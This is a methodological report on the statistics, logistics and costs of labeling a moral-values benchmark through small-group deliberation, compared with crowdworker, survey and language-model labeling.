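Members of a group hear the same arguments from the same people, so their answers become more alike. In the college event that Goyal and colleagues studied, even people who said nothing tended to shift their views in line with the support voiced in their room. Different groups hear different arguments, so their answers can move further apart. *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014) found both changes in one experiment, where discussion reduced the variance within groups by 30% and raised the standard deviation of the groups' averages by about 40%.

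The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between groups. At 0, answers from the same group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and at 1, everyone in a group gives the same answer.

If each answer has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average answer in a group of $m$ people is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

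The second term on the left adds up what each member shares with each of the others. The expression in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of people by it gives the effective sample, the number of independent people who would give an equally precise answer. For the 60 people who discuss each item in the example:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Standard error of an even split, in percentage points |
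|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60 | 6.5 |
| 0.02 | 1.18 | 51 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 32 | 8.9 |
| 0.4 | 4.60 | 13 | 13.8 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the 95% interval for an item that splits people evenly would run from about 33% to 67%. Errors of this size also lower models' scores. If 80% of the population would choose one option on an item after discussion, a model that predicts exactly 80% should score 100 under SimBench's basic formula. Even with a correlation of 0.02, chance errors in the label would reduce its average score to about 85.

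### How alike group members become

The figure of 0.02 comes from the health-evidence trial, in which Carman and colleagues found correlations "mostly below 0.02" and did not adjust for them. That figure is probably too low for labeling, because most of the trial's survey questions were about medical evidence in general, and people's answers should be most alike on the exact question they have just discussed. Even a correlation of 0.02 adds 22% to the variance in groups of twelve.

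Moral dilemmas may produce much higher correlations between group members' ratings. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, gave groups of four people ten dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. Members rated an action privately, agreed on a rating as a group, and then rated it privately again. The average variance within groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4. If members of a group started out no more alike than strangers and the overall spread of ratings stayed the same, the correlation after discussion was about 0.4.

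These groups had to reach agreement, which a labeling project would not require. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues studied 372 groups from 21 deliberative polls, where nobody asked participants to agree. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of opinions within groups fell by an average of only 0.013.

Even that small change may correspond to a correlation well above 0.02. From the middling starting value of 0.245 that Luskin and colleagues use, that change reduces the variance by about 10%. If the overall spread of opinion stayed the same, the correlation would be about 0.1. But the overall spread probably shrank too, since the variance in the Meta forums fell by about 6% or 7% among people who merely answered the survey twice. Allowing for that lowers the estimate to about 0.04.

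For moral items, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.19 within teams of three that chatted for ten minutes about whether a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. In some teams, the third member was an AI. The correlation is for how well people supported their claims, so their verdicts could be more or less alike.

A project should probably plan for a correlation of 0.1 and then measure the actual value in a pilot. On an evenly split item, chance alone would make the share in favor vary between rooms of ten with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. A correlation of 0.02 would raise this to 17 points, and one of 0.1 to 22. Distinguishing 16 points from 17 takes a great many rooms, so researchers should estimate the correlation from all the pilot items together. Organizers can also keep the correlation down by telling groups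 that they don't need to agree and by collecting answers privately.

### Order and fatigue

An item's position in the hour-long session can affect its label. People are fresh for the early items, which also get more time if the group overruns. By the last item, people have had practice at arguing with one another, but they may be tired.

The usual remedy is to rotate the order. In the seven-item table, each item comes up once first, once second and once third. In the 3,000-item example, each item goes to six groups and has five possible places, so it can take every place once and one of them twice. Organizers on the Stanford platform usually set the item order themselves. They would need a separate agenda for each room anyway, so they could write the rotation into those agendas.

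Rotating the order of the items spreads the effect of order evenly across them, but doesn't remove it from any one discussion. It also makes the average effect easy to measure, because each position would have 3,600 discussions. If people spoke less or answered more carelessly on the fifth item than on the first, the organizers could cut each session to four items, which would raise the total from 3,600 room-hours to 4,500.

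### Spillover between items

Discussing one item can also change people's answers to another. A group that has just decided a restaurant owner must follow a ruinously expensive hygiene rule may treat the pesticide dealer's dilemma as already settled. Some of this is desirable, because people should apply their principles consistently. But anyone using the benchmark will read the label as a judgment of the dealer's case alone, so it should not depend on which items the group discussed earlier.

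Discussing one issue may have little effect on people's opinions about an unrelated one. In the New Haven experiment by Farrar and colleagues, discussing the airport for a morning barely changed participants' opinions on revenue sharing. The experiment tested only one pair of issues and gave each a whole session, so the result may not hold for groups that discuss five dilemmas in an hour.

Related issues are more of a concern. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied a day of meetings on the US budget deficit, with 2,793 people at 339 randomly assigned tables in 19 cities. Their statistical model separated shifts along a general left–right scale from shifts on a single proposal, and they found both. Persuasion at one table could therefore shift its members' views on several budget questions at once.

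The block design limits how much one item can affect answers to another, because no two items appear together in more than one room. The dealer's dilemma would appear with different items in each of its six rooms, so each of those items could affect at most a sixth of its answers. Researchers could also check whether people judge the dealer differently after a dilemma about obeying the law than after one about family.

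### One briefing for related items

Putting related items in the same session reduces preparation. If each set of 25 covered one topic, such as conflicts between business and the environment, the project could write 120 shared briefings and add only a few lines of background and the main arguments for each item. People would read one briefing and then discuss five cases it covered.

Grouping items this way increases spillover and makes errors more likely to fall in the same direction. Suppose researchers want the average approval across the 25 items in a set, and the correlation within rooms is 0.1. The standard error would be about 1.8 percentage points if people's answers to the five items in a session were unrelated, and 4.0 if everyone answered all five alike. The actual standard error would lie between these values, closer to 4.0 for items that raise the same principle. A slanted briefing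 would also bias all 25 labels, and adding rooms would not correct that bias.

Organizers could test how much this matters by running ten of the sets twice, once with related items together and once with the same items scattered among other topics. The second run would add 300 room-hours. If the labels differed no more than expected by chance, the project could keep the shared briefings.

### People who come back

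The 36,000 participant-hours could come from 36,000 people who attend once or from 3,600 who attend ten times. Returning participants are easier to recruit and need no tutorial. Many people would probably be willing to return. In the health-evidence trial, participants rated the value of the event at 3.5 to 3.7 out of 4, on a measure that included whether they would do something similar again.

But people who have judged fifty dilemmas are no longer much like the public they are supposed to represent. They may have become better at weighing reasons or settled into a routine. The health-evidence trial excluded anyone who had joined an interview or focus group study in the previous six months, presumably to avoid practiced respondents.

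*Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* describes a small panel that returned for several meetings to value 41 health scenarios. After discussion, members changed only 16 of 441 responses. They may have had little left to learn from one another, or been reluctant to revise an answer they had just given. Attendance also varied, with one member considering all 41 scenarios and another only 16. With only about eleven answers per scenario, one unusual member can affect dozens of labels.

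A pool of 3,600 makes that much less likely. Organizers should still form new groups for every session, because ten people who stayed together for ten hours would probably grow more alike. They could also reserve some places in each room for newcomers and check whether veterans answer the same items differently. Nobody should discuss the same item twice, because simply answering a question again can change the spread of answers.

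### People who never arrive

About a quarter of the people assigned to the health-evidence trial's two-hour meeting never took part. At that rate, filling the example's 36,000 places would take about 48,000 sign-ups.

Across the whole trial, 79% of college graduates took part, compared with 68% of people with no education beyond high school. This lowered the less-educated group's share of the sample only slightly, from 18% to 17%. In the example, however, 17% is about ten people per item, too few to calculate reliable weights for each item separately. Researchers would do better to calculate weights from all the participants together.

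Organizers should assign items to rooms instead of to people, because the software fills rooms as people arrive. If an evening produces too few rooms, they can move the leftover agendas to the next session without changing the design. They should also spread each item's six rooms over different days, so that one badly attended evening or one news story does not affect all its answers.

Rooms may also be smaller than planned. At an October 2025 event on the Stanford platform with 3,028 participants, rooms averaged about six people. If the rooms in the example averaged seven, each item would have 42 people, and the standard error at a correlation of 0.1 would rise from 8.9 to 9.8 points. The increase is modest because smaller rooms also have a smaller design effect. For the same reason, organizers who are short of people should usually run all the planned rooms with slightly fewer people instead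 of canceling some.

### More groups per item or more items

The same 18,000 discussions could cover more items less precisely or fewer items more precisely.

| Groups per item | Items | People per item | Standard error if the correlation is 0.02 | Standard error if it is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,000 | 30 | 9.9 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 3,000 | 60 | 7.0 | 8.9 |
| 12 | 1,500 | 120 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 750 | 240 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

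The standard errors are in percentage points, for an item that splits people evenly. Halving them takes four times as many groups.

The right balance depends on how people will use the benchmark. If they want only a model's average score, more items are better. Let $\sigma_I^2$ be the variation in a model's true score from item to item, and $\sigma_R^2$ the extra variation that comes from using one room's answers instead of the population's. With $r$ rooms per item and a total of $B$ discussions, the variance of the average score is roughly

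$$\frac{r\,\sigma_I^2 + \sigma_R^2}{B}$$

This is smallest when $r$ is 1, because a new item provides information about both the rooms and the range of items, while another room for an old item provides information only about the rooms.

Assigning only one group to each item would still be a mistake, because researchers could not tell whether a surprising verdict came from the item or from one persuasive person in the group. Scores based on distance, like SimBench's, also fall as labels become noisier. On the item where 80% of the population favor one option, the perfect model would score about 79 on average with three groups and 89 with twelve, at a correlation of 0.02. Scores from two benchmarks with different numbers of groups per item would therefore need a correction before they could be compared, and estimating that correction takes at least two groups per item.

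Relying on individual labels requires many more groups per item. If 60% of the public favor an action, six groups could easily produce an estimate of 50% or 70%. A developer that wanted to cite the verdict on the pesticide dealer would need about 24 groups for that item, and could free them up by assigning only three groups to items where errors matter less.

Smaller rooms would also improve precision. If the 60 people for each item met in twelve groups of five, the standard error at a correlation of 0.1 would fall from 8.9 to 7.6 points. The project would still take 36,000 participant-hours, but it would need 7,200 room-hours, which is feasible when software moderates. Each person would also have twice as long to speak. But five people bring fewer perspectives than ten, and a forceful speaker may sway a small room more easily. If that pushed the correlation above about 0.23, the gain would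 disappear.

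## What a deliberated label costs

The 3,000-item plan takes 36,000 participant-hours. Organizers would have to recruit participants, pay them for that time, prepare the items and run the rooms. Some of these costs don't depend on the number of items, so the average cost of a label can be far higher than the cost of adding one more.

### A formula for the total

For $Q$ items, each discussed by $n$ people for $t$ hours, the total cost is roughly

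$$C = F + Q\left[\,b + n\,t\left(w + s + \frac{R}{h}\right)\right]$$

where

- $F$ is the fixed cost of designing the project, setting up the software and analyzing the results
- $b$ is the cost of preparing one item, mainly its briefing
- $w$ is a participant's hourly pay
- $s$ is the cost of supervising the rooms, per participant-hour
- $R$ is the cost of recruiting one person who turns up
- $h$ is the number of hours that person then takes part.

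Labeling one more item costs the amount in square brackets. The average cost per item is that amount plus $F/Q$, so the average falls as the benchmark grows.

The term $R/h$ is easy to overlook. If recruiting someone costs $100 and they come for one hour, recruitment adds $100 to the cost of that hour. If they come for ten hours, it adds $10 to the cost of each hour.

Gelauff and colleagues count recruitment and overall coordination as fixed costs of an online event. That makes sense for a single poll, where the number of people is set in advance. A labeling project needs more people as it adds items, so most of its recruitment is a variable cost.

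Software is a small part of the total. According to People Powered's *Determine the total cost*, some participation platforms are free and others cost thousands of dollars a month, sometimes with an extra charge for AI. It also says that many developers do not post their prices. The open-source system from Pei and colleagues has no license fee, but someone still has to pay for servers and any language model it uses. Even at $5,000 a month for six months, software would add $10 to the cost of each of 3,000 labels.

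### What assemblies have cost

*Frequently asked questions* by Involve, a UK charity that runs citizens' assemblies, includes an indicative budget for a local assembly of about 50 people who meet for 32 hours.

| Part of the budget | Cost |
|---|---|
| Participants: invitations, selection, payments and travel | £20,000–£30,000 |
| Running the meetings, including facilitators | £20,000–£30,000 |
| Preparation and design | £15,000–£25,000 |
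| Venue, catering and accessibility | £7,500–£15,000 |
| Reporting and contact with participants | £3,000–£6,000 |
| Expenses for experts and advisers | £500–£1,500 |
| Total | £66,000–£107,500 |

This comes to £1,320 to £2,150 per person, or £41 to £67 per participant-hour. About 30% goes on preparation, experts and reporting, which would cost about the same for a somewhat larger group.

The budget also gives a rough value for $R$. Participants receive about £75 a day, or £300 each over two weekends. That leaves £100 to £300 per person for invitations, selection and travel.

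Actual budgets are often much higher. Involve's *How much does a citizens’ assembly cost?* gives £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* mentions budgets from $26,000 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

The most useful budget for this question comes from a German national assembly on foreign policy, because its organizers planned it as an in-person event and then held it online during the pandemic. A 2021 report by the administration of the Bundestag, the German parliament, gives the budgets for both formats. For the French climate convention, the total cost comes from Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Der französische Klima-Bürgerrat* (2021) and the number of members from *Climate Assembly in Germany*. Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll in Brussels with people from all 27 EU countries, cost €10 million,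 according to a press release on the German science news service idw.

| Event | Total | People | Per person | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German assembly, as planned in person | €2.3 million | 160 | €14,400 | €177,000 (13 subtopics) |
| German assembly, as held online | €1.85 million | 160 | €11,600 | €142,000 (13 subtopics) |
| French climate convention, in person | €5.39 million | 150 | €35,900 | €36,200 (149 proposals) |
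| Europolis, in person | €10 million | 348 | €28,700 | €5 million (2 topics) |

The per-question figures are not comparable, because a subtopic such as climate policy contains many possible proposals. The Europolis total is also doubtful, because it is very high for one weekend, even with travel from 27 countries, and the press release does not break it down.

The German assembly met for 50 hours, so it cost about €231 per participant-hour online, compared with €288 in the original plan. Both are several times Involve's local figure. One reason is the work of choosing and dividing the topic, which included focus groups in five regions, a survey, and a workshop with politicians and civil society groups. A benchmark builder would face a similar cost in deciding which items to include.

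Even these totals can leave out a lot of donated work and other support. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* (2025) reports that an assembly in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a city budget of $150,000, but that private support and volunteered staff time brought its value close to $500,000. The Bundestag's administration did not know how much unpaid or sponsored work had gone into the German assembly.

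### How much cheaper online events are

Published budgets for online deliberative polls are scarce. *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) puts the cost of an in-person national poll at six or sometimes seven figures. It says recruiting an online sample costs a "tiny fraction" of what it costs to transport, lodge and feed people, but gives no total.

More recent writers make the same claim just as vaguely. Nesta reports that its online workshops cost less than its in-person ones but does not say by how much. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* (2026) contrasts Stanford's platform with the "prohibitive costs" of flying hundreds of people to a hotel. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* mentions the promise of "more cost-effective" participation.

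The claim is surely right, but the German figures suggest a saving of only about 20%. That assembly still had human moderators and experts, and it needed technicians on call, a telephone hotline and equipment to lend. The figures compare an early plan with a final bill, so other changes could explain part of the difference.

An automated moderator should save more. Hiring the venue and running the meetings account for about 42% of Involve's budget. An online event without facilitators would avoid most of that, along with participants' travel costs, but the other costs would hardly change.

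The missing prices would matter less if organizers published what they paid for each part of a deliberation. Someone planning a benchmark could then leave out catering and still see what it costs to recruit a person or check a briefing.

### Participant-hours per question

Gelauff and colleagues record how long people spent in the platform's rooms, so events can be compared without prices. The 2021 climate and energy poll took 4,219 participant-hours, or about 59 for each of its 72 survey questions. The groups probably discussed only 12 to 24 agenda items, which works out to 176 to 352 participant-hours per item.

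The same correction raises the figures for other events. The 2023 forum on chatbots had 38 proposals, but according to Stanford CDDRL these were answers to ten basic questions, such as whether chatbots should be designed to be human-like.

| Event | Participant-hours | Survey questions or proposals | Hours per question or proposal | Topics or agenda items | Hours per topic or item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
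| Climate poll, 2021 | 4,219 | 72 | 59 | 12 to 24 (estimate) | 176 to 352 |
| Meta's forum on harassment, 2022 | 19,060 | 71 | 268 | 11 | 1,733 |
| Forum on chatbots, 2023 | 3,243 | 38 | 85 | 10 | 324 |

These hours cover only time in the small-group rooms. People also spent time reading the briefing, listening to experts and answering surveys, and organizers normally have to pay for that time too.

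The 3,000-item plan allows only 12 participant-hours per item. Each person would spend 12 minutes on an item, which is not much less than in the climate poll, where five scheduled hours on 12 to 24 items gave people about 13 to 25 minutes for each. The plan needs fewer participant-hours per item mainly because 60 people would discuss each one instead of about a thousand, so its labels would be much less precise.

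### Pricing the 3,000 items

Twelve participant-hours at an assumed $20 an hour cost $240 per item, or $720,000 in pay for the whole benchmark. The rate is a reasonable guess. Involve's £75 a day is a little over £9 an hour, assuming an eight-hour day. In 2002 and 2003, Luskin and colleagues paid most of their online participants $300 for eight one-hour sessions, or $37.50 an hour, and gave computers to those who had none. At that rate, pay alone would come to $1.35 million.

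A full budget requires more guesses. Suppose recruiting a person costs $100, each recruit attends ten sessions, and preparing an item costs $100. If 40 rooms run at once, the project needs 90 one-hour sessions. Five staff might each work two hours per session at $50 an hour.

| Part | Total | Per item |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 36,000 hours | $720,000 | $240 |
| Recruiting 3,600 people | $360,000 | $120 |
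| Preparing the items | $300,000 | $100 |
| Supervising the rooms | $45,000 | $15 |
| Fixed costs | $200,000 | $67 |
| Total | $1,625,000 | $542 |

Pay is less than half of the total cost. The average label costs $542, while labeling one more item costs $475 because the fixed costs are already covered. For a benchmark of 100 items, the average would be $2,475, but an extra item would still cost $475.

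As a rough check, the whole project would cost about £1.5 million to £2.4 million at Involve's rate of £41 to £67 per participant-hour, and €8.3 million at the German assembly's €231. The estimate in the table is at the low end, as expected for a project without venues or facilitators, but a real project could easily exceed it.

Recruitment is the largest uncertainty in the cost. If each person took part only once, the project would need 36,000 people, recruitment would cost $3.6 million, and the average label would cost $1,622. Letting people return would save far more than cutting their pay. Missed appointments also raise the cost. If a quarter of the people who sign up never arrive, $75 per sign-up becomes $100 per participant.

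Preparation time affects the cost less. If people spent 15 paid minutes per session reading the briefing and answering the survey, pay would rise from $240 to $300 per item.

The formula also gives the cost of a more precise label. Adding a seventh group of ten to an existing item costs about $63, because the item's briefing is already written. Halving the standard error takes 24 groups instead of six, which raises the cost of an item from $475 to $1,600 before fixed costs.

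### Crowdworkers, surveys and models

Quick labels cost far less. If five crowdworkers each spend 30 seconds on an item, their two and a half minutes of work cost about $0.83 at $20 an hour, before any marketplace fee. Thirty seconds is more than enough for a one-line question but too short for a case like the pesticide dealer's, which has four actions to compare. If each worker spent two minutes, the label would cost $3.33.

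The usual standard for a survey question is a probability sample, in which researchers draw people at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. If 1,000 people spent 30 seconds each on the question, their time would cost $167 at the same rate. A survey company would charge more, since it also has to pay for recruitment and overhead.

Labeling with a language model requires no participants. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If a model reads 500 tokens and writes 500, at an assumed $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a label costs 1.5 cents. Even if these prices were wrong by a factor of ten, the comparison wouldn't change much.

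| Source of the label | People per item | Time per person | Cost per item | Cost of 3,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | None | None | $0.015 | $45 |
| Crowdworkers | 5 | 30 seconds | $0.83 | $2,500 |
| Probability sample | 1,000 | 30 seconds | $167 | $500,000 |
| Six deliberating groups | 60 | 12 minutes | $240 | $720,000 |

The table includes only people's pay or the model's fee. A deliberated label costs 288 times as much as one from five crowdworkers because it uses 12 times as many people and each of them spends 24 times as long. Only the extra time is for discussion, and quick answers from 60 crowdworkers without discussion would cost $10.

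A large survey costs nearly as much as deliberation, so a benchmark builder who can afford to put every item to a national sample could instead have small groups discuss most of them.

### When more answers cannot replace discussion

For $240, a project could collect quick answers from 1,440 crowdworkers. Their average would be very stable, but it would measure how crowdworkers respond after 30 seconds. A probability sample would represent the general public instead, but respondents would have no more time to think. Luskin and colleagues argue that everyday polls reveal opinions that are not particularly informed or thoughtful, because few people know or think much about politics.

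Asking the same people again does not help either. James Fishkin told Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019) that the control group in the 2019 America in One Room poll "didn't change appreciably" on the issues, while the participants changed dramatically. In the most striking case, reported by Peace Magazine, support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from about 80% to 40% over the weekend. Few items will shift that much, especially after an hour online instead of a weekend together.

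Nesta found a smaller gap when it had more than 630 people in 12 English local authorities discuss climate policies. Participants rated seven of the ten policies 12% higher on average than respondents to an online poll did. Some of that gap may exist because the people who agreed to spend an evening on climate policy already liked the policies.

Let $d$ be the distance that discussion would move the population's answer to an item. If $n$ people give quick answers, the expected squared error of their average, as an estimate of the deliberated answer, is

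$$d^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual answers. Adding people shrinks the second term but has no effect on the first.

In the Habermas Machine experiments, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose by 12 percentage points after deliberation. On an item like that, a quick survey would miss the shift, so its typical error in estimating deliberated opinion would be 12.1 points with 1,000 people and 12.0 with 10,000. If opinion were evenly split and the correlation within groups were 0.1, six deliberating groups of ten would have a typical error of about 9 points, and 24 such groups would have a typical error of 4.4.

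If discussion would move opinion on an item by only 3 points, the survey of 1,000 people would be off by about 3.4 points, making it clearly more accurate than the six groups. The survey and the six groups would be equally accurate if discussion moved opinion by nearly 9 points. With 24 groups, the break-even shift is about 4 points. So for many items, a large, quick survey may estimate the public's considered judgment better than a small deliberation does.

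That requires a rough estimate of how much discussion changes people's judgments, which a quick survey cannot provide, however many people answer it. A project could get this estimate by having groups discuss a random sample of its items. At $475 per item, a sample of 200 would cost $95,000, plus any part of the fixed costs that the sample required.

Repetition helps even less with a model. Asking it the same question 1,000 times would cost $15 and would measure its answers precisely, but they would be close to what people would conclude after discussion only if the model predicts those conclusions accurately. If it made the same mistake every time, its answers would look like strong agreement.

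## Choosing which items to deliberate

A project that can't discuss all 3,000 items could discuss the contested ones and keep quick labels for the rest. Crowdworkers would first answer every item alone, and researchers would score how much they disagreed on each. Groups would then discuss the items with the highest scores until more discussion was unlikely to change the verdict. This plan works only if disagreement beforehand reliably predicts where discussion matters, which is far from certain.

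### Scoring disagreement

One common score is entropy. If a share $p$ of workers answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. With more than two options, each option's share $p_k$ adds a term $-p_k \log_2 p_k$. A simpler score is the vote margin, the gap between the two most popular options. Suppose ten workers choose among the four actions in the pesticide dealer's dilemma:

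| Votes for the four actions | Entropy | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 1.36 | 60 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 | 10 |

The second row is more contested than the third by entropy, but much less contested by margin. A benchmark that records one best action should use the margin, because the second row, unlike the third, has a clear winner. Entropy makes more sense if the benchmark records the whole distribution.

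Either score is unreliable with few workers. If 80% of people would choose one of two options, five workers will still be unanimous about a third of the time, and ten workers 11% of the time. At two minutes per answer and $20 an hour, ten labels for each of the 3,000 items would cost $20,000.

Some disagreement comes only from careless work. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a project in which agreement between annotators fell from 92 to 60 on a standard index over successive batches, partly because people had started labeling without much thought. Annotators often confused negative and neutral in every batch, which reflected real ambiguity in the language, but the later decline affected all pairs of labels. A project that sent the items with the most disagreement to discussion would have picked many from the later batches that didn't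 need it.

Giving each worker the items in a different random order would help. Researchers could also have five new workers relabel the 1,200 highest-scoring items before choosing 600 of them. That would cost about $4,000, less than deliberating 17 items.

Shortcuts for predicting which items people will disagree on don't work very well. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, asked crowdworkers to predict whether others would agree with them. Their predictions were better than chance on a factual task, but not when the task was to judge whether product reviews were sarcastic. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, trained a model to predict which online comments would split five raters three to two on toxicity. Without information about who the raters were, the model was right 70% of the time, but 70% of the comments had no such split,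 so always predicting no split would have been as accurate. The model's scores were still somewhat useful for ranking comments. Given one comment with a three-to-two split and one without, it would rank them correctly about 69% of the time.

### MicroTalk and Cicero

Crowdsourcing researchers first used disagreement to trigger debate on factual tasks, where they could check the answers. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. The rules were tricky. For example, a national official counted as having lived in the country, but working in a city did not count as living there.

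The first worker to give an answer also wrote a reason for it. Later workers who disagreed saw that reason and could change their minds, but the workers never talked to one another. Each step paid five cents, with five-cent bonuses for good reasons and correct final answers. On 20 hard sentences, this method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote on the same budget and 64% for a vote weighted toward reliable workers. Adding voters barely helped, because the majority was wrong on many sentences.

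The 84% depended on screening the workers. In an early version, bad arguments drew almost as many people away from correct answers as good arguments drew toward them. Drapeau and colleagues therefore kept only workers who wrote complex explanations, as measured by a readability formula. Screening this way for a value benchmark would exclude many people with less education, whose judgments should count as much as anyone's.

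The team also tried arguments written by experts, which changed people's answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for workers' arguments. However, the changes were no more likely to be toward the correct answer. Moral items have no correct answer to check the changes against, so the experts' arguments would look more successful.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single opposing argument with a live text debate between two workers who disagreed. On 23 questions of the same kind, debating raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, while reading one opposing argument raised it by 6.8. The samples were small, with 38 workers debating and 12 reading. In a word game with seven to ten possible answers, debate raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% among 12 workers.

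| Payment | Sentence task | Word game |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Passing the training | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Initial answer | $0.05, plus $0.05 for a written reason | $0.20 if correct |
| Reading an opposing argument | $0.05 | Not used |
| Debate | $0.50 | $0.50, plus $0.25 for ending with the correct answer |

These rates were meant to pay about $7 an hour. A debate on the sentence task took an average of 225 seconds of a worker's time, compared with 14 seconds to reconsider after reading an argument. On average, workers who debated had 7.7 debates and gained 16.7 points in about 29 minutes, while those who read arguments read 16.8 and gained 6.8 points in less than four minutes. Reading gave more improvement per minute, but debate gave more in total. Workers spent much of the debating time waiting for a partner to respond, and Chen and colleagues recommend saving debate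 for the hardest tasks, including difficult test sets for AI.

A 225-second debate would cost $2.50 for the pair at the $20 an hour assumed for the 3,000-item plan. Thirty pairs would give 60 answers for $75, compared with $240 for six groups of ten. However, each person would hear one opponent instead of nine other people, and it is unclear how much that would matter for a moral item.

### When to stop

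Cicero only paired people who disagreed, and never paired the same two people twice on one question. The process therefore had to end when no new pairs were left, though organizers could stop it earlier if enough people agreed.

This rule makes sense when one person may have spotted the right answer. If nine workers say yes and one says no, the dissenter can debate all nine and perhaps convince them. On a moral item, the same rule would make a person with an unusual view argue up to nine times in a row, while each of the others argued only once, and the label would look unanimous if that person gave in.

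A value benchmark needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on participants agreeing. One option is to stop adding groups to an item when another group would hardly change its label. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, a third group would typically move the label on an evenly split item by about nine percentage points, and a seventh by about three.

If only the majority verdict matters, organizers can convene fewer groups for clear cases. If the first three groups average 80% in favor, more groups would rarely overturn the majority. But stopping early would distort a benchmark that records distributions. Organizers would stop early on some items because the first groups happened to lean too far one way, and the labels for those items would exaggerate agreement. Fixing the number of groups in advance is safer for this kind of benchmark.

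### Labels for toxic comments and moderation

More recent projects have applied the same idea to judgments with no official answer. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) describes a simple version, in which annotators labeled speech samples alone and then reviewed the majority vote on each one. They discussed a sample as a group if everyone had given a different answer or if anyone objected to the majority's choice. The group could label the sample "No consensus", or "Cannot say" if its members agreed that nobody could tell.

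A value benchmark could borrow both features. Letting one person flag an item would catch some cases where a lopsided vote hides a serious objection. Recording "No consensus" would separate items on which people really disagree from items that are unclear.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, separated ambiguity from disagreement before any discussion. Each worker rated a comment's toxicity by marking a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. Wide ranges meant the comment was ambiguous, while narrow ranges in different places meant people disagreed. For the most ambiguous comments, they added context by showing workers the comment being replied to. They sent the most disputed comments to groups of two or three workers for live discussion, and paid each person $20 for an hour with ten discussions.

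These discussions produced guidelines instead of labels. One guideline was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. New workers then rated the comments using the guidelines. Disagreement fell by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth of comments. Across all comments, average disagreement rose slightly, but the change was not significant.

The most disputed tenth was only five comments, and part of the drop in disagreement may be regression to the mean. That probably doesn't explain all of it, since giving new workers more context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the same comments. The larger concern for a value benchmark is that everyone else would be following a few people's guideline, so disagreement would fall even if nobody had reconsidered their views.

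*Venire* instead tested ways to make moderators' decisions match what a majority of raters would decide. Its panels voted without discussion. In a simulation, sending just over 30% of comments to a panel worked about as well as sending all of them, though a more realistic test needed 60%. Choosing the comments with the highest predicted disagreement did not help, because when opinion is almost evenly split, an extra vote is nearly as likely to come from the minority as from the majority. Choosing comments on which the first rater's decision differed from the predicted majority worked better.

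Small deliberations would have the same problem. An evenly split dilemma may be the most interesting to discuss, but it is also where six groups are least likely to settle which side has the majority. Discussing it just to break a tie isn't worthwhile, but it is if people's answers shift or if the benchmark needs their reasons.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

People can disagree about the pesticide dealer for several reasons. One worker may have missed that the ban is already in force, and another may assume the fine would be small. Others may differ over whether "best" means best for the dealer's family or best for the public. Discussion can resolve all of these disagreements, but rewriting the item would take less work and would help everyone who reads it later.

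Other people may understand the case the same way and still disagree about how much a son owes his father when the law is against him. Discussion might change some minds, but there may be no mistake to correct. The right label is then a distribution of answers, perhaps with the main reason for each.

Schaekermann and colleagues tested what makes disagreements resolvable by putting crowdworkers who had disagreed about a label into text discussions, mostly in groups of three with one dissenter. Afterwards, each person privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, a vague definition or conflicting evidence. On the factual task, groups that did agree were more likely to be right when members blamed the disagreement on missing context.

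But overall, groups agreed about sarcasm, the subjective task, at least as readily as about the factual questions, after adjusting for the reasons members gave. People may be able to settle matters of interpretation by talking. They may also have agreed because the researchers offered a 50-cent bonus if the whole group chose the correct answer.

Asking people how confident they are helps show why they disagree. In *Wikibench* (2024), 12 Wikipedia editors labeled 757 edits as damaging or not, discussed some of them, and marked the labels they were unsure about. An edit was probably ambiguous if editors disagreed and were unsure, but if they were confident, they more likely had different views, as when some applied a style rule strictly and others thought readability mattered more. The system kept every individual label alongside the agreed one.

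The editors also agreed on some edits without much confidence. Selecting items by disagreement would miss these, even though people who are unsure may benefit most from discussion. Confident people can also disagree because some of them are wrong about facts, not because their values differ. Researchers could also ask annotators of disputed items what information would change their answers. An item needs rewriting if many annotators name the same missing fact, and should go to discussion if most say that nothing would change their answer.

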